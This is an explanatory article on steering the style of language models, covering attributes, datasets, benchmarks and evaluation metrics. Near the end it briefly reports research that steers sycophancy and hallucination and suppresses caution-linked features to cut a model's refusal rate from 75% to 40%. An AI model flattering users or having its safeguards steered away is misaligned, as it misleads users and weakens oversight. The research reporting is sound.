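# Steering the style of language models beyond sentiment and toxicity

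## What does it mean to steer a language model's style?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, it can express the same information in many ways, such as an official notice or a message to a friend. Steering a model means deliberately pushing its output towards a chosen attribute, such as formality. This can be done with a written instruction, extra training, or a change to the numbers the model computes while it writes. The wider field is called controllable text generation. It overlaps with older work on text style transfer, in which a program rewrites an existing sentence in a different style.

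Style steering has mostly everyday uses. For example, a teacher might need a news article that a beginner in English can read, or a company might want civil replies from its support chatbot.

### The attributes

A style attribute is a property of how a text is written, such as its formality or politeness, that can vary while the content stays roughly the same. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how a model writes from what it writes about. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) compares style to a light filter over fixed content, which changes the phrasing but not the facts.

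The examples below show how this plain message changes when it is steered along each of seven attributes: "The council plans to close Mill Street to cars on Sundays. Send me your comments by Friday."

| Attribute | What varies | The message after a push |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive, negative or neutral feeling | "Good news! The council plans to close Mill Street to cars on Sundays. I'd love to have your comments by Friday." |
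| Toxicity | Insults, threats and other abuse | "Those clowns on the council plan to close Mill Street to cars on Sundays. Send me your comments by Friday, if you morons can write." |
| Formality | Official or casual register | "The council intends to prohibit motor traffic on Mill Street on Sundays. The deadline for the submission of comments is Friday." |
| Politeness | Consideration for the reader | "The council plans to close Mill Street to cars on Sundays. Could you please send me your comments by Friday?" |
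| Reading level | How hard the text is to read | "The town wants to stop cars on Mill Street each Sunday. Tell me what you think by Friday." |
| Emotional tone | One particular emotion, here fear | "I lie awake over this: the council plans to close Mill Street to cars on Sundays. Send me your comments by Friday, before it's too late." |
| Stance | For, against or neutral towards a proposal | "The council is right to close Mill Street to cars on Sundays. Send me your comments by Friday." |

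Formality and politeness are easy to confuse. The formal version above is more official than the original but no politer. Formal English tends to use nouns rather than verbs and full names rather than abbreviations, as Jin, Jin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, whereas politeness shows up in choices like asking instead of ordering. They add that politeness depends on culture, and that the large politeness dataset, drawn from emails at the energy company Enron, mainly reflects North American habits.

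Formal writing also tends to be hard to read, but formality and reading difficulty can vary separately. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separate dimensions. It bases reading difficulty on the length of sentences and words, and formality on the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

Emotional tone is a more specific label than sentiment. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I am furious about the delay", whose sentiment is negative and whose emotion is anger. Diallo and colleagues work with six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman regarded as basic: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

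### Where style runs into content

The definition above is less clear-cut than it sounds. Jin and colleagues describe two ways researchers separate style from content. Linguists treat the manner of expression as style and the meaning as content. Machine-learning researchers more often start with two sets of text and treat whatever differs between them as style. Their stock example is a collection of Yelp reviews split into high and low ratings. A program that learns to rewrite low-rated sentences as high-rated ones has learned to turn "the food was awful" into "the food was great", which changes what the sentence says about the food.

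Jin and colleagues accordingly list formality, politeness, toxicity and simplicity as features of style, but put sentiment, topic and political slant under "content preferences". *Text Style Transfer* (2020), another survey, notes that changing the sentiment arguably changes the meaning too. Even removing toxicity can change the meaning. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate safe output with the input "His child is really stupid" and the reply "It's wrong to say that; it could cause harm", which keeps none of the input's content.

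Stance is the hardest case. It is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a claim or proposal, or, in the wording of *Stance Detection* (2023), how a person would answer a proposition. Stance can differ from sentiment. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" is cheerful but hostile to Trump. On Mill Street, "I'm sick of the fumes, and the closure can't come soon enough" is bad-tempered but firmly supports the closure. A text can also express a stance on someone it doesn't name. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example of a tweet attacking Mitt Romney, from which a reader can infer probable support for Barack Obama.

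Stance resembles the other attributes in one respect: changing "the council is right" to "the council is wrong" preserves the topic, the register and the facts about the street. But it also reverses the claim. *Text Style Transfer* defines content as the subject matter or the argument that an author wants to deliver, and by that definition reversing the stance changes the content.

Outputs from steered models also suggest that some attributes can't be changed without changing the content. *From Black Box to Controller* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies one method to sentiment, toxicity, stance and politeness. In one example, the model was given the opening "But the lack of financial aid would". Without steering, it continued that many young people would be unable to get a job. When steered towards support, it continued that the lack of aid would improve the lives of people in poverty,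 which is a different claim and not just a change of tone. It makes sense to require that steering for politeness preserve every claim. Steering for stance has to change at least one, so it makes sense to require only that the topic and the undisputed facts stay the same.

### How a model writes, and where control gets in

To predict the next word, a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in steering experiments, each vector has 768 numbers.

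The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small). Each layer combines a token's running vector, called the residual stream, with information from earlier tokens and adds the result back to the running vector. The numbers the model computes at each layer for each token are called activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the latest token into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

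P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose the model has finished the first sentence about Mill Street and only three tokens could start the next: "Send" with a logit of 2, "Could" with 1 and "Kindly" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The program then either draws a token at random with these probabilities, which is called sampling, or picks the most likely one. It appends the token to the text and repeats the procedure.

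The probability of a complete text is the product of one factor per token, p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Liang and colleagues define controllable generation by adding a condition C, such as "polite", to every factor, so that each becomes p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, C). Style is spread over many tokens, so most methods steer at every step. Each token also affects the ones that follow. Once the model has written "Could", for example, "you please" becomes a far more likely continuation.

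Control can enter at four places, and researchers commonly sort the methods by them.

- Prompting puts the request into the input, as tokens ahead of the model's own text.
- Training changes the weights, the stored numbers with which the layers compute, before anyone puts the model to use.
- Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations during generation, typically by adding a steering vector, a direction in activation space that strengthens the attribute, to the residual stream.
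- Control of token probabilities comes after the last layer and raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens before sampling.

The last of these is the easiest to show with numbers. Adding 1.5, the amount An and colleagues settled on for their method, to the logit of "Could" raises its probability from 24% to 59%.

The families overlap more than a list suggests. A prompt affects the output only through the activations it produces, so Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, analyse prompting as a form of activation steering. They found that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely changes those of others, a pattern that popular activation methods fail to reproduce. The families differ in the point at which a person intervenes, but they all work by changing token probabilities.

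The point of entry also affects who can steer a model and how precisely they can set the strength. Anyone who can use a model can prompt it, while activation steering needs access to the model's internals, so experimenters mostly use small models with downloadable weights. Interventions on activations or logits have a numerical steering strength. Diallo and colleagues raised theirs from 0 to 0.35 in small steps and stopped there because the text often became incoherent at higher values. Prompts describe the strength in words, such as the "slightly" and "much" that Chang and colleagues used to request small and large changes from the models they tested.

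### Three task formats

Researchers test steering on three kinds of task. In continuation, the model receives the opening of a text and continues it. Chen and colleagues use openings that already lean toward one style, steer the model toward the opposite style, and count how many continuations switch. The opening makes a switch harder. In their sentiment test, unsteered GPT-2 small never followed a negative opening with a positive continuation. This format suits base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

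In rewriting, the model starts from a complete text and changes its style. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "Come and sit!" becomes "Please consider taking a seat". *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) sets three conditions for success: the output has a different style, keeps the content, and reads as if a person had written it. Chang and colleagues test rewriting on news stories, Reddit posts, passages from novels, and film and television synopses, with requests to make a text harder to read or more formal.

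In the remaining format, a user asks something and the model answers. Diallo and colleagues used 19 prompts, including a request to comment on a customer's review of a business, and had 190 people rate the emotion in the answers. Because the model has no source text whose content it must preserve, it can come across as more joyful by mentioning happier things. That would count as an error in a rewriting test but counts as a success here.

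So there is good reason to expect results to differ between formats, and some direct evidence that they do. The cleanest comparison concerns grammar, not style. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense in two models on three tasks. When the models could write any sentence, 94% and 96% of the outputs were usable sentences in the intended tense. When the models had to repeat a given sentence, or convert it to another tense, after seeing worked examples, the best result was 73%. Steering for aspect, the difference between "is driving" and "has driven", dropped as low as 18% on these tasks. The given sentence strongly influences the output, and steering has to overcome that influence. If style behaves like tense, a method that scores well on answering questions may score much lower on rewriting.

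A steering vector's effect can change with the writing task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built steering vectors from answers to short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, then used them on emails and summaries. Many traits weakened, more of them in summaries than in emails, but a tweet-like style became stronger. Different language models scored the two settings, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

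Some experiments test steering with multiple-choice questions, which are quick to score. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) checked whether such results carry over to open-ended answers, for three behaviours outside the usual list of styles. The results for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, carried over well. Its average score was 1.35 when the researchers steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when they steered towards it. The results for hallucination, the invention of facts, did not carry over, and its score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way the researchers steered. In 12 of 288 matched sets of answers, at least one answer ran on without stopping, a failure that a multiple-choice test could not have revealed.

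## Why do most tests use sentiment and toxicity?

Most steering experiments use the same few tasks. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, name four that dominate: including required words, avoiding toxicity, controlling sentiment and keeping to a topic. Only toxicity and sentiment concern how a text is written. Liang and colleagues listed nearly the same tasks in their survey and asked for more tests of linguistic style.

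The field could have tested a wider range of styles. In 2017 Jessica Ficler and Yoav Goldberg trained a model to write film reviews with settings for sentiment, length, and how professional, personal or descriptive the review should sound. Of these, only sentiment became a standard test.

### How the test sets spread

The sentiment tests go back largely to *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a steering method called PPLM. A small extra model scores how strongly a text shows an attribute, and PPLM uses that score to adjust GPT-2's activations as it generates text. The extra model for sentiment had about 1,000 trainable parameters, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 it steered. Given the opening "The potato", the steered model could produce a warning that potatoes make you fat or enthusiastic praise for a family recipe for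 potato chips. Dathathri and colleagues demonstrated PPLM on seven topics and on sentiment. They also used it to reduce toxicity, by adjusting the activations to lower a toxicity detector's score.

PPLM can work with any attribute for which someone can build a suitable scoring model, but later researchers kept to the attributes of the original demonstration, and often to its prompts. Its sentiment test used 15 short, handwritten openings. For *CTRLEval*, Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022) needed texts on which to compare automatic scores with human ratings. They noted that controlled generation had no standard benchmark, so they chose sentiment and topic because many earlier papers had used them, and they reused the 15 openings. Four models each generated three texts per opening and sentiment, 360 in all. *DuNST* (Feng, Yi and colleagues, 2022) used the same 15 openings and added 85 from IMDb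 film reviews. The team did the same in its next paper, *KEST* (Feng, Yi and colleagues, 2023).

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a test set for toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts*, to measure how often a language model produces abusive text without being asked to. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with the Perspective API, a commercial tool. It estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then cut every sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt.

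Gehman and colleagues have a model continue each prompt 25 times, then record the highest toxicity score and whether any continuation scores at least 0.5. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, and the far larger GPT-3 did so for 50%.

Developers of large models also adopted the set. Google's *GLaM* (2021) used it, following two earlier groups, and found that more toxic prompts tended to produce more toxic continuations from the model. In contrast, the toxicity of the human-written second halves is almost unrelated to that of the prompts, because a toxic sentence in this dataset usually has its toxic words in only one half. This is partly a result of how the sentences were sampled, so the human-written halves are a poor guide to how people normally continue a sentence.

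Other researchers use only a small part of the set. Gehman and colleagues identified 1,225 prompts that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation, with a score of 0.9 or more, from each of the five unmodified models they tested. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked harmless but ended in an opening quotation mark or in half of a stock phrase, such as "full of". Feng and colleagues tested both DuNST and KEST on 203 "challenging" prompts with toxicity below 0.5, taken from a 2022 paper by Qian and colleagues. With ten continuations per prompt, the whole detoxification test has 2,030 sentences per method. Such a test shows whether a method works on prompts known to cause trouble, but it provides little information about how the method affects ordinary writing.

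### Does a shortage of data explain it?

Ashok and Póczos argue that the methods themselves narrowed the choice, because nearly all of them need a labelled dataset. The reason is clearest in the formula behind PPLM and many of its successors:

P(text | polite) ∝ P(text) × P(polite | text)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The language model supplies P(text), the probability of a text without steering. A style classifier has to supply P(polite | text), the probability that a given text is polite.

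Three tokens could follow the first sentence about Mill Street: "Send" at 67%, "Could" at 24% and "Kindly" at 9%. A classifier might estimate the chance of a polite sentence at 20% after "Send", 80% after "Could" and 90% after "Kindly". Multiplying each token's probability by the classifier's estimate and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives "Send" about 33%, "Could" 47% and "Kindly" 20%. This method needs a classifier, and training one requires examples that people have already labelled polite or impolite.

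Researchers often need a classifier both to steer the model and to score its output. If the same classifier did both, a method could score well by exploiting that classifier's mistakes, so many researchers train a separate one for each, preferably on different data. Sentiment has plenty of data for both. Liang and colleagues list seven datasets commonly used to train such classifiers for sentiment and emotion, two for topic and two for toxicity, but none for formality, politeness or stance.

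However, datasets for these attributes exist. The table compares some of them with the data that Chen and colleagues used for toxicity, sentiment and stance.

| Attribute | Dataset | Size | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Jigsaw toxic comments | about 155,000 comments | Online comments |
| Sentiment | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 3,452 examples (the part used) | Film reviews |
| Formality | GYAFC | about 110,000 sentence pairs | Informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with formal rewrites |
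| Politeness | Stanford Politeness Corpus | about 11,000 requests | Requests on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange |
| Stance | StanceSentences | 972 sentences | Political discourse |

A shortage of datasets could explain why most tests leave out stance, but it fits politeness less well and formality hardly at all. The formality dataset GYAFC came out in 2018, a year before PPLM, and the politeness corpus came out in 2013. Ashok and Póczos included a formality dataset in ConGenBench, the collection of test material that accompanies their paper, but their own experiments covered toxicity, sentiment and topic, plus three attributes that were new to the field: sensationalism, excitement and irony.

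Steering also doesn't always need much data. Chen and colleagues steer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features. They select the features that are active more often in, for example, polite texts than in impolite ones, and report comparable performance with only 600 examples. By that standard, 972 sentences are enough for steering, but they are few for testing, especially since the same collection was used both to find the stance features and to evaluate the result.

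A shortage of labelled data seems to limit the scoring of results more than the steering itself. Feng and colleagues designed two self-training methods, DuNST and KEST, for cases where labels are scarce, but tested them on IMDb's film reviews, which have many labels. They trained on only 5% of the labelled reviews, then scored the results with a classifier trained on the full set. They would not have had such a classifier for an attribute with few labels.

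The data for the usual attributes have problems too. According to Ashok and Póczos, nearly all work on avoiding toxicity relies on classifiers trained on a Jigsaw dataset in which fewer than 15% of the examples are toxic. Sentiment classifiers are often trained on film reviews and then applied to text that continues a news story or a chat. The Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Its scores also match human judgement less closely on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues found that their own ratings correlated with the tool's at 0.83 for 100 web documents, but at 0.65 for 100 texts by GPT-2. Toxicity became a standard test despite these problems, so poor data alone do not put researchers off an attribute.

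### Published results and safety

A more immediate reason to repeat a test is that it already has baselines, the published results of earlier methods. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for calling sentiment and toxicity suitable for comparing methods. They compare their method with seven others on sentiment and eight on toxicity. They found no relevant baselines for stance and politeness, so they trained GPT-2 in two ways, once by adjusting all its weights and once with LoRA, a technique that needs less computing power and trains a small add-on. Testing an unusual attribute therefore takes more work and produces a less impressive table of results. Each new paper on sentiment also adds another baseline, which makes sentiment more attractive to the next team.

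Toxicity scores from different papers are less comparable than they appear in the tables. Two papers tested PPLM on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the output with the Perspective API. Gehman and colleagues reported that PPLM cut the share of non-toxic prompts that led to toxic text from 48% to 17%, while Chen and colleagues reported almost no change, from 52.0% to 51.8%.

Part of the gap may come from the set-up. PPLM took 14 seconds to generate a text, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, against 25 for the other methods. With fewer continuations, PPLM had fewer chances to produce a toxic one, which makes its results look better. Chen and colleagues warn that model size also varies in their toxicity table, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the steering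 method. A shared test set makes it easy to compare numbers from different papers, but those numbers may not measure the same thing.

Safety is the other strong reason, at least for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues, who had applications such as autocomplete in mind, present abusive output as an obstacle to deploying language models safely. The GLaM team argued that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be a serious problem for a product. Nearly everyone also agrees that less toxicity is better, so a developer can aim to reduce it in every product without asking the users. The right level of formality, by contrast, depends on who is writing to whom.

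This argument doesn't apply to sentiment. A gloomy film review harms nobody, and Liang and colleagues point out that positive output is not inherently better than neutral output. Researchers test sentiment because it is convenient. Film and product reviews come with ratings that can serve as labels with almost no extra work, and PPLM included a sentiment test that later papers could easily copy. Toxicity would probably have become a standard test even without these advantages.

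### What chatbot builders ask for

The usual tests are a poor match for the styles people request when they build a chatbot. For *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, for papers on chatbots and dialogue systems published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of the 586 papers they read in full, 125 contained prompts that told a chatbot what style to use, and they collected the style words from those prompts.

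Sixteen words occurred in at least five papers. Cho and colleagues set aside "concise", "detailed" and "short", because they planned to hold the length of answers constant in their own experiments, and kept the other thirteen:

| Style word | Papers |
|---|---|
| helpful | 17 |
| empathetic | 15 |
| friendly | 12 |
| expert | 8 |
| engaging, informative | 7 each |
| curious, polite | 6 each |
| caring, efficient, impartial, outgoing, professional | 5 each |

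Neither "positive" nor "non-toxic" is among these words. Developers may see no need to ask for civility, since the makers of chat models already train them to be civil. A few of the words, especially "friendly", come close to sentiment, but a friendly reply can still contain bad news.

The list doesn't offer an obvious replacement for the old tests either. "Formal" is missing from it, although style-transfer researchers have studied formality for years, and "polite" appears in only 6 of the 125 papers. The survey found 461 terms, and 349 of them appear in only one paper each. Some are near-synonyms, such as "concise", "short" and "brief". Demand is spread over so many words that no research group has much reason to build a large dataset for any one of them. The survey covers research prototypes, not commercial products, whose instructions may differ.

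### Are politeness and stance new territory?

Several papers had steered politeness or formality before Chen and colleagues called the steering of stance and politeness "innovative tasks" that earlier papers had barely explored, so their claim is wrong if taken broadly. In 2016 Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch controlled politeness in machine translation from English to German, where the translator has to choose between the familiar "du" and the polite "Sie". Tong Niu and Mohit Bansal generated polite dialogue in 2018. In 2021 Kevin Yang and Dan Klein tested FUDGE, one of the best-known methods for controlling token probabilities, on formality in translation.

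Researchers have controlled political attributes before, too. Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues rewrote comments with a Democratic or Republican slant in 2018. The survey by Liang and colleagues describes PCTG-X, a system that controls the stance and style of social media posts. In 2025, before Chen and colleagues' paper, Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein used activation steering to make models write from a more liberal or more conservative viewpoint.

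The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to activation steering of free continuation, where Chen and colleagues had no published results on politeness or stance to compare with. Much of the earlier work concerns translation, dialogue or rewriting existing sentences, and it often requires training a model for the purpose. What is known about these attributes is spread across neighbouring fields that use different models and tests, and a researcher who looks only for directly comparable results can easily miss it.

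### Doing without a labelled dataset

Language models have since become good enough to produce some of the missing data themselves. Ashok and Póczos propose a procedure that starts from a set of prompts and a description of the attribute in plain words:

1. The model to be steered continues every prompt in its ordinary way.
2. A capable language model reads the description, and if available a few worked examples, and labels each continuation.
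3. The labelled continuations serve as training data for a classifier, which then does the job that once took a human-labelled dataset.

This lets researchers study attributes for which nobody has collected data. Suggested attributes include the style of a Gen-Z teenager and text that a five-year-old can understand. It also removes the mismatch between film reviews and news, because the classifier learns from the kind of text it will later judge. However, if an unsteered model rarely writes like a teenager, the collection will contain few examples of that style. The labels also depend on how well the labelling model understands the description. Human raters mostly preferred the results of simply prompting for the attribute to those of methods that use such classifiers.

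A pair of prompts can be enough for activation steering. Chen and colleagues describe asking a model about Microsoft's revenue, once plainly and once with an added request not to reveal sensitive data. The difference between the activations during the two answers indicates which features are associated with caution. Nobody has to label the answers, because the prompt determines which one counts as cautious. The method relies on the model following instructions, so it suits chat models better than base models such as GPT-2.

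The larger change is in scoring, which had needed the most data. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare texts, can replace the second classifier. Chen and colleagues used a version of Alibaba's Qwen with two prompts, one for stance and one for politeness. Cho and colleagues used a single question for all thirteen of their words, changing only the word itself (for example, which of two responses is more polite). Older methods would have required thirteen labelled datasets for the same experiment.

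It is less certain how far such judges can replace human labels. Cho and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.5, repeat more than 844,000 of the comparisons. It agreed with the original judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on 76% of them, where chance would give 50%. When they averaged the verdicts for each pair of requested and judged style, the two judges' results had a correlation of 0.98. The judges therefore agree much more on general tendencies than on individual texts. However, two language models can misjudge politeness in the same way, and Cho and colleagues stress that agreement between models doesn't show that people would agree.

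### Activation steering has its own usual tests

Research on activation steering has partly moved beyond sentiment and toxicity, but prominent papers now favour a few other behaviours. Kenneth Li and colleagues developed *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make models answer more truthfully. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024), Nina Panickssery and colleagues tested steering vectors on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In a separate paper, Chen and colleagues mainly test sentiment and toxicity but add a small trial on refusal. Suppressing features linked to caution lowered the refusal rate on 20 requests from 75% to 40%. In one of their examples, the model stopped refusing but gave an unsupported answer.

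These behaviours concern what a model is willing to say and whether it is right, and few of them count as style. Researchers chose them for familiar reasons. Each matters for safety, and several already had a question set. Li and colleagues took theirs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Panickssery and colleagues drew many of theirs from multiple-choice questions that Anthropic had written with the help of a language model. Steering researchers have no comparable shared set of questions for formality or politeness.

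## How can anyone tell that a text has become more polite or formal?

Suppose someone steers a model to make the request "Send me your comments by Friday" politer. To judge the result, they have to check each of the three conditions for a successful rewrite, which Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, call style transfer intensity, content preservation and naturalness. Most other researchers speak of fluency rather than naturalness. An output can succeed on two of the three and fail on the other:

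| Output | Politer? | Same content? | Fluent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send me your comments by Friday." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Thank you so much for your kindness." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Please kindly comments me by Friday please send thank." | Yes | Yes | No |

If each "yes" earns one point, all three outputs average two thirds, although they fail in different ways. Many researchers prefer the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores' product, which is zero if any score is zero.

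In practice, this doesn't help much. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) combined the best of the older automatic measures for each aspect in this way and compared the result with people's overall ratings. The correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.32 for English texts with changed sentiment and −0.04 for English texts with the toxicity removed.

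A single score also doesn't show how strongly a method was set to change the style. Mir and colleagues ran three early systems for rewriting Yelp reviews at several settings each. In all three, content preservation and naturalness fell as the style changed more. Two of the systems performed about equally well across their settings, but comparing one at its weakest setting with the other at its strongest would have made them look very different. Steering strength can distort comparisons in the same way, so a fair comparison needs results at several strengths. Chang and colleagues' "steering error" counts both how far a model misses the requested change and how far it shifts other attributes.

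### Style classifiers

Researchers usually measure style by running a style classifier over the outputs and reporting the percentage it assigns to the target class. Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, surveyed 45 papers on style transfer and found that more than 80% used a style classifier.

A percentage of this kind reflects only whether each text crosses the classifier's threshold. If the estimated probability that a text is polite rises from 10% to 45%, the text still counts as impolite and the percentage stays the same. Mir and colleagues therefore measure how far the probability moves, which here is 35 percentage points. Their measure correlated slightly better with human scores than the percentage did (0.56 against 0.54 for the better of two classifiers). In *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style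 Transfer*, Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recommend replacing the classifier with a regression model, which predicts a rating on a scale from very informal to very formal.

A classifier's training data also matter. Lai and colleagues trained two formality classifiers from the same language model. The one trained on GYAFC, the collection of informal sentences with formal rewrites, reached 94.4% accuracy. The one trained on sentences that people had rated for formality, which the team split into two classes, reached 58.6%. The "formality accuracy" reported in two papers may therefore come from very different classifiers.

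A classifier that is accurate on human-written sentences may still misjudge machine-written ones. Briakou and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on formality, and most of the classifiers in them scored 80% to 90% on held-out text. They then checked whether automatic measures and human raters had ranked the same system best. The two disagreed in 40% of cases overall. They differed in seven of eleven comparisons on style and four of six on fluency, but in only one of eleven on meaning.

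### A formula for formality

A formula avoids the need for training data. The best known comes from the systems theorist Francis Heylighen and the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele. Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*, define formality as the avoidance of ambiguity. "I'll see him tomorrow" makes sense only to someone who knows who is speaking, about whom and when. "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999" makes sense to anyone. Pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections tend to depend on context in this way, while nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles tend to supply it. This gives the score

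F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

where each term is a percentage of all the words in the text. Here it is for three versions of the request about Mill Street:

| Version | Words | Nouns, adjectives, prepositions, articles | Pronouns, verbs, adverbs, interjections | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: "Send me your comments by Friday." | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50 |
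| Formal: "The deadline for the submission of comments is Friday." | 9 | 8 | 1 | 89 |
| Polite: "Could you please send me your comments by Friday?" | 9 | 3 | 6 | 33 |

For the formal version, the score is (88.9 − 11.1 + 100) / 2 = 88.9. So far the measure works as intended. But the polite version scores lower than the blunt one because "could", "you" and "please" all reduce the score, even though few readers would call the polite version less formal.

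The formula also ignores which words a writer chooses within a part of speech. "Send me your gripes by Friday" scores 50, the same as the original. *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (Lahiri and Lu, 2011) gives the examples "How r u?" and "How are you?", which both score 0 because each consists of an adverb, a verb and a pronoun. The formula ignores word order too, so a scrambled version of the formal sentence would still score 89.

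Heylighen and Dewaele designed the score for longer texts. They advise using a few hundred words and calculating it for single sentences only as an illustration. The score works well on large collections. In Dutch, conversation scored about 39 to 44, novels 52 and newspapers 68. It works less well on single sentences. Lahiri (2015), in *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature*, had people rate 7,032 sentences from blogs, news sites and online forums. Their ratings correlated with the score at 0.34, and at only 0.07 among the forum sentences. The ratings correlated more strongly with the number of characters in a sentence, at 0.59.

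Length is not a good measure of formality. Formal sentences tend to be longer, but a steered model can also pad its answers without making them more formal. A test should therefore keep length roughly constant, as Cho and colleagues did for their chatbot styles.

### Content and fluency

The most common measure of content preservation is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the word sequences that two texts share. When researchers compare an output with its source, an unchanged copy gets a perfect score, and the changes they asked for lower the score. The plain and formal versions of the request share the words "comments" and "Friday" but no sequence of two words. "Don't send me your comments by Friday" means the opposite of the original but shares almost all of its wording.

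Mir and colleagues reduce the problem by masking words associated with the style before comparing the texts. Masking also raised agreement between human raters on content from 0.17 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means chance. It works for reviews in which "horrible" becomes "marvelous", but it is harder to apply to politeness, because making a sentence polite often changes its whole construction.

For fluency, most researchers use perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

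perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token of an ordinary sentence a probability of 10%, the sentence's perplexity is 10. Suppose that strong steering for politeness makes a model write "thank you so much" five times in a row, and that each word is one token. The first four tokens might also have a probability of 10%, but the other sixteen repeat them and might have 90% each. The text's perplexity is then about 1.7. By this measure the useless text is far more fluent than the ordinary sentence, and a politeness classifier would probably give it a high score too.

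Good writing can also score badly on perplexity, because unusual names and slang raise it. Mir and colleagues found no significant correlation between a sentence's perplexity and human ratings of its naturalness. A model trained to score fluency can do better. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, used a regression model whose fluency scores had a correlation of 0.46 with human ratings.

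A measure of diversity can detect the repetition that perplexity misses. Diallo and colleagues use the entropy of the words in a text, −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is each word's share of the total. The repeated thanks contain four different words in equal shares, so the entropy is 2 bits. Twenty different words would give 4.3 bits, even if they made no sense together. Entropy therefore misses nonsense that perplexity can detect, so it makes sense to report both measures. Longer texts also tend to have higher entropy, which is another reason to keep length constant.

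### LLM judges and win rates

An LLM judge can score all three aspects from a written instruction. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two such judges with older measures on English texts. Each cell of the table below gives two correlations with human ratings, the first for changed sentiment and the second for removed toxicity.

| Aspect | Older measure | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Classifier: 0.51, 0.36 | 0.92, 0.74 | 0.16, 0.20 |
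| Content | BLEU: 0.24, 0.14 | 0.42, 0.46 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Fluency | GPT-2 perplexity: 0.13, 0.06 | 0.43, 0.16 | 0.17, 0.16 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best judge of style, while the small Llama model did worse than an ordinary classifier. Even GPT-4 was much weaker on content and fluency. Readers therefore can't tell much about the quality of an LLM judge unless the paper names the model and checks its judgments against people's. Newer models may well be better judges, but these results cover only the two usual attributes.

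Many impressive figures for LLM judges also come from averages. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between human and LLM style scores, calculated on average scores for five models in four styles. Such averages can help rank methods, but they don't show whether a judge can tell if a particular email is polite.

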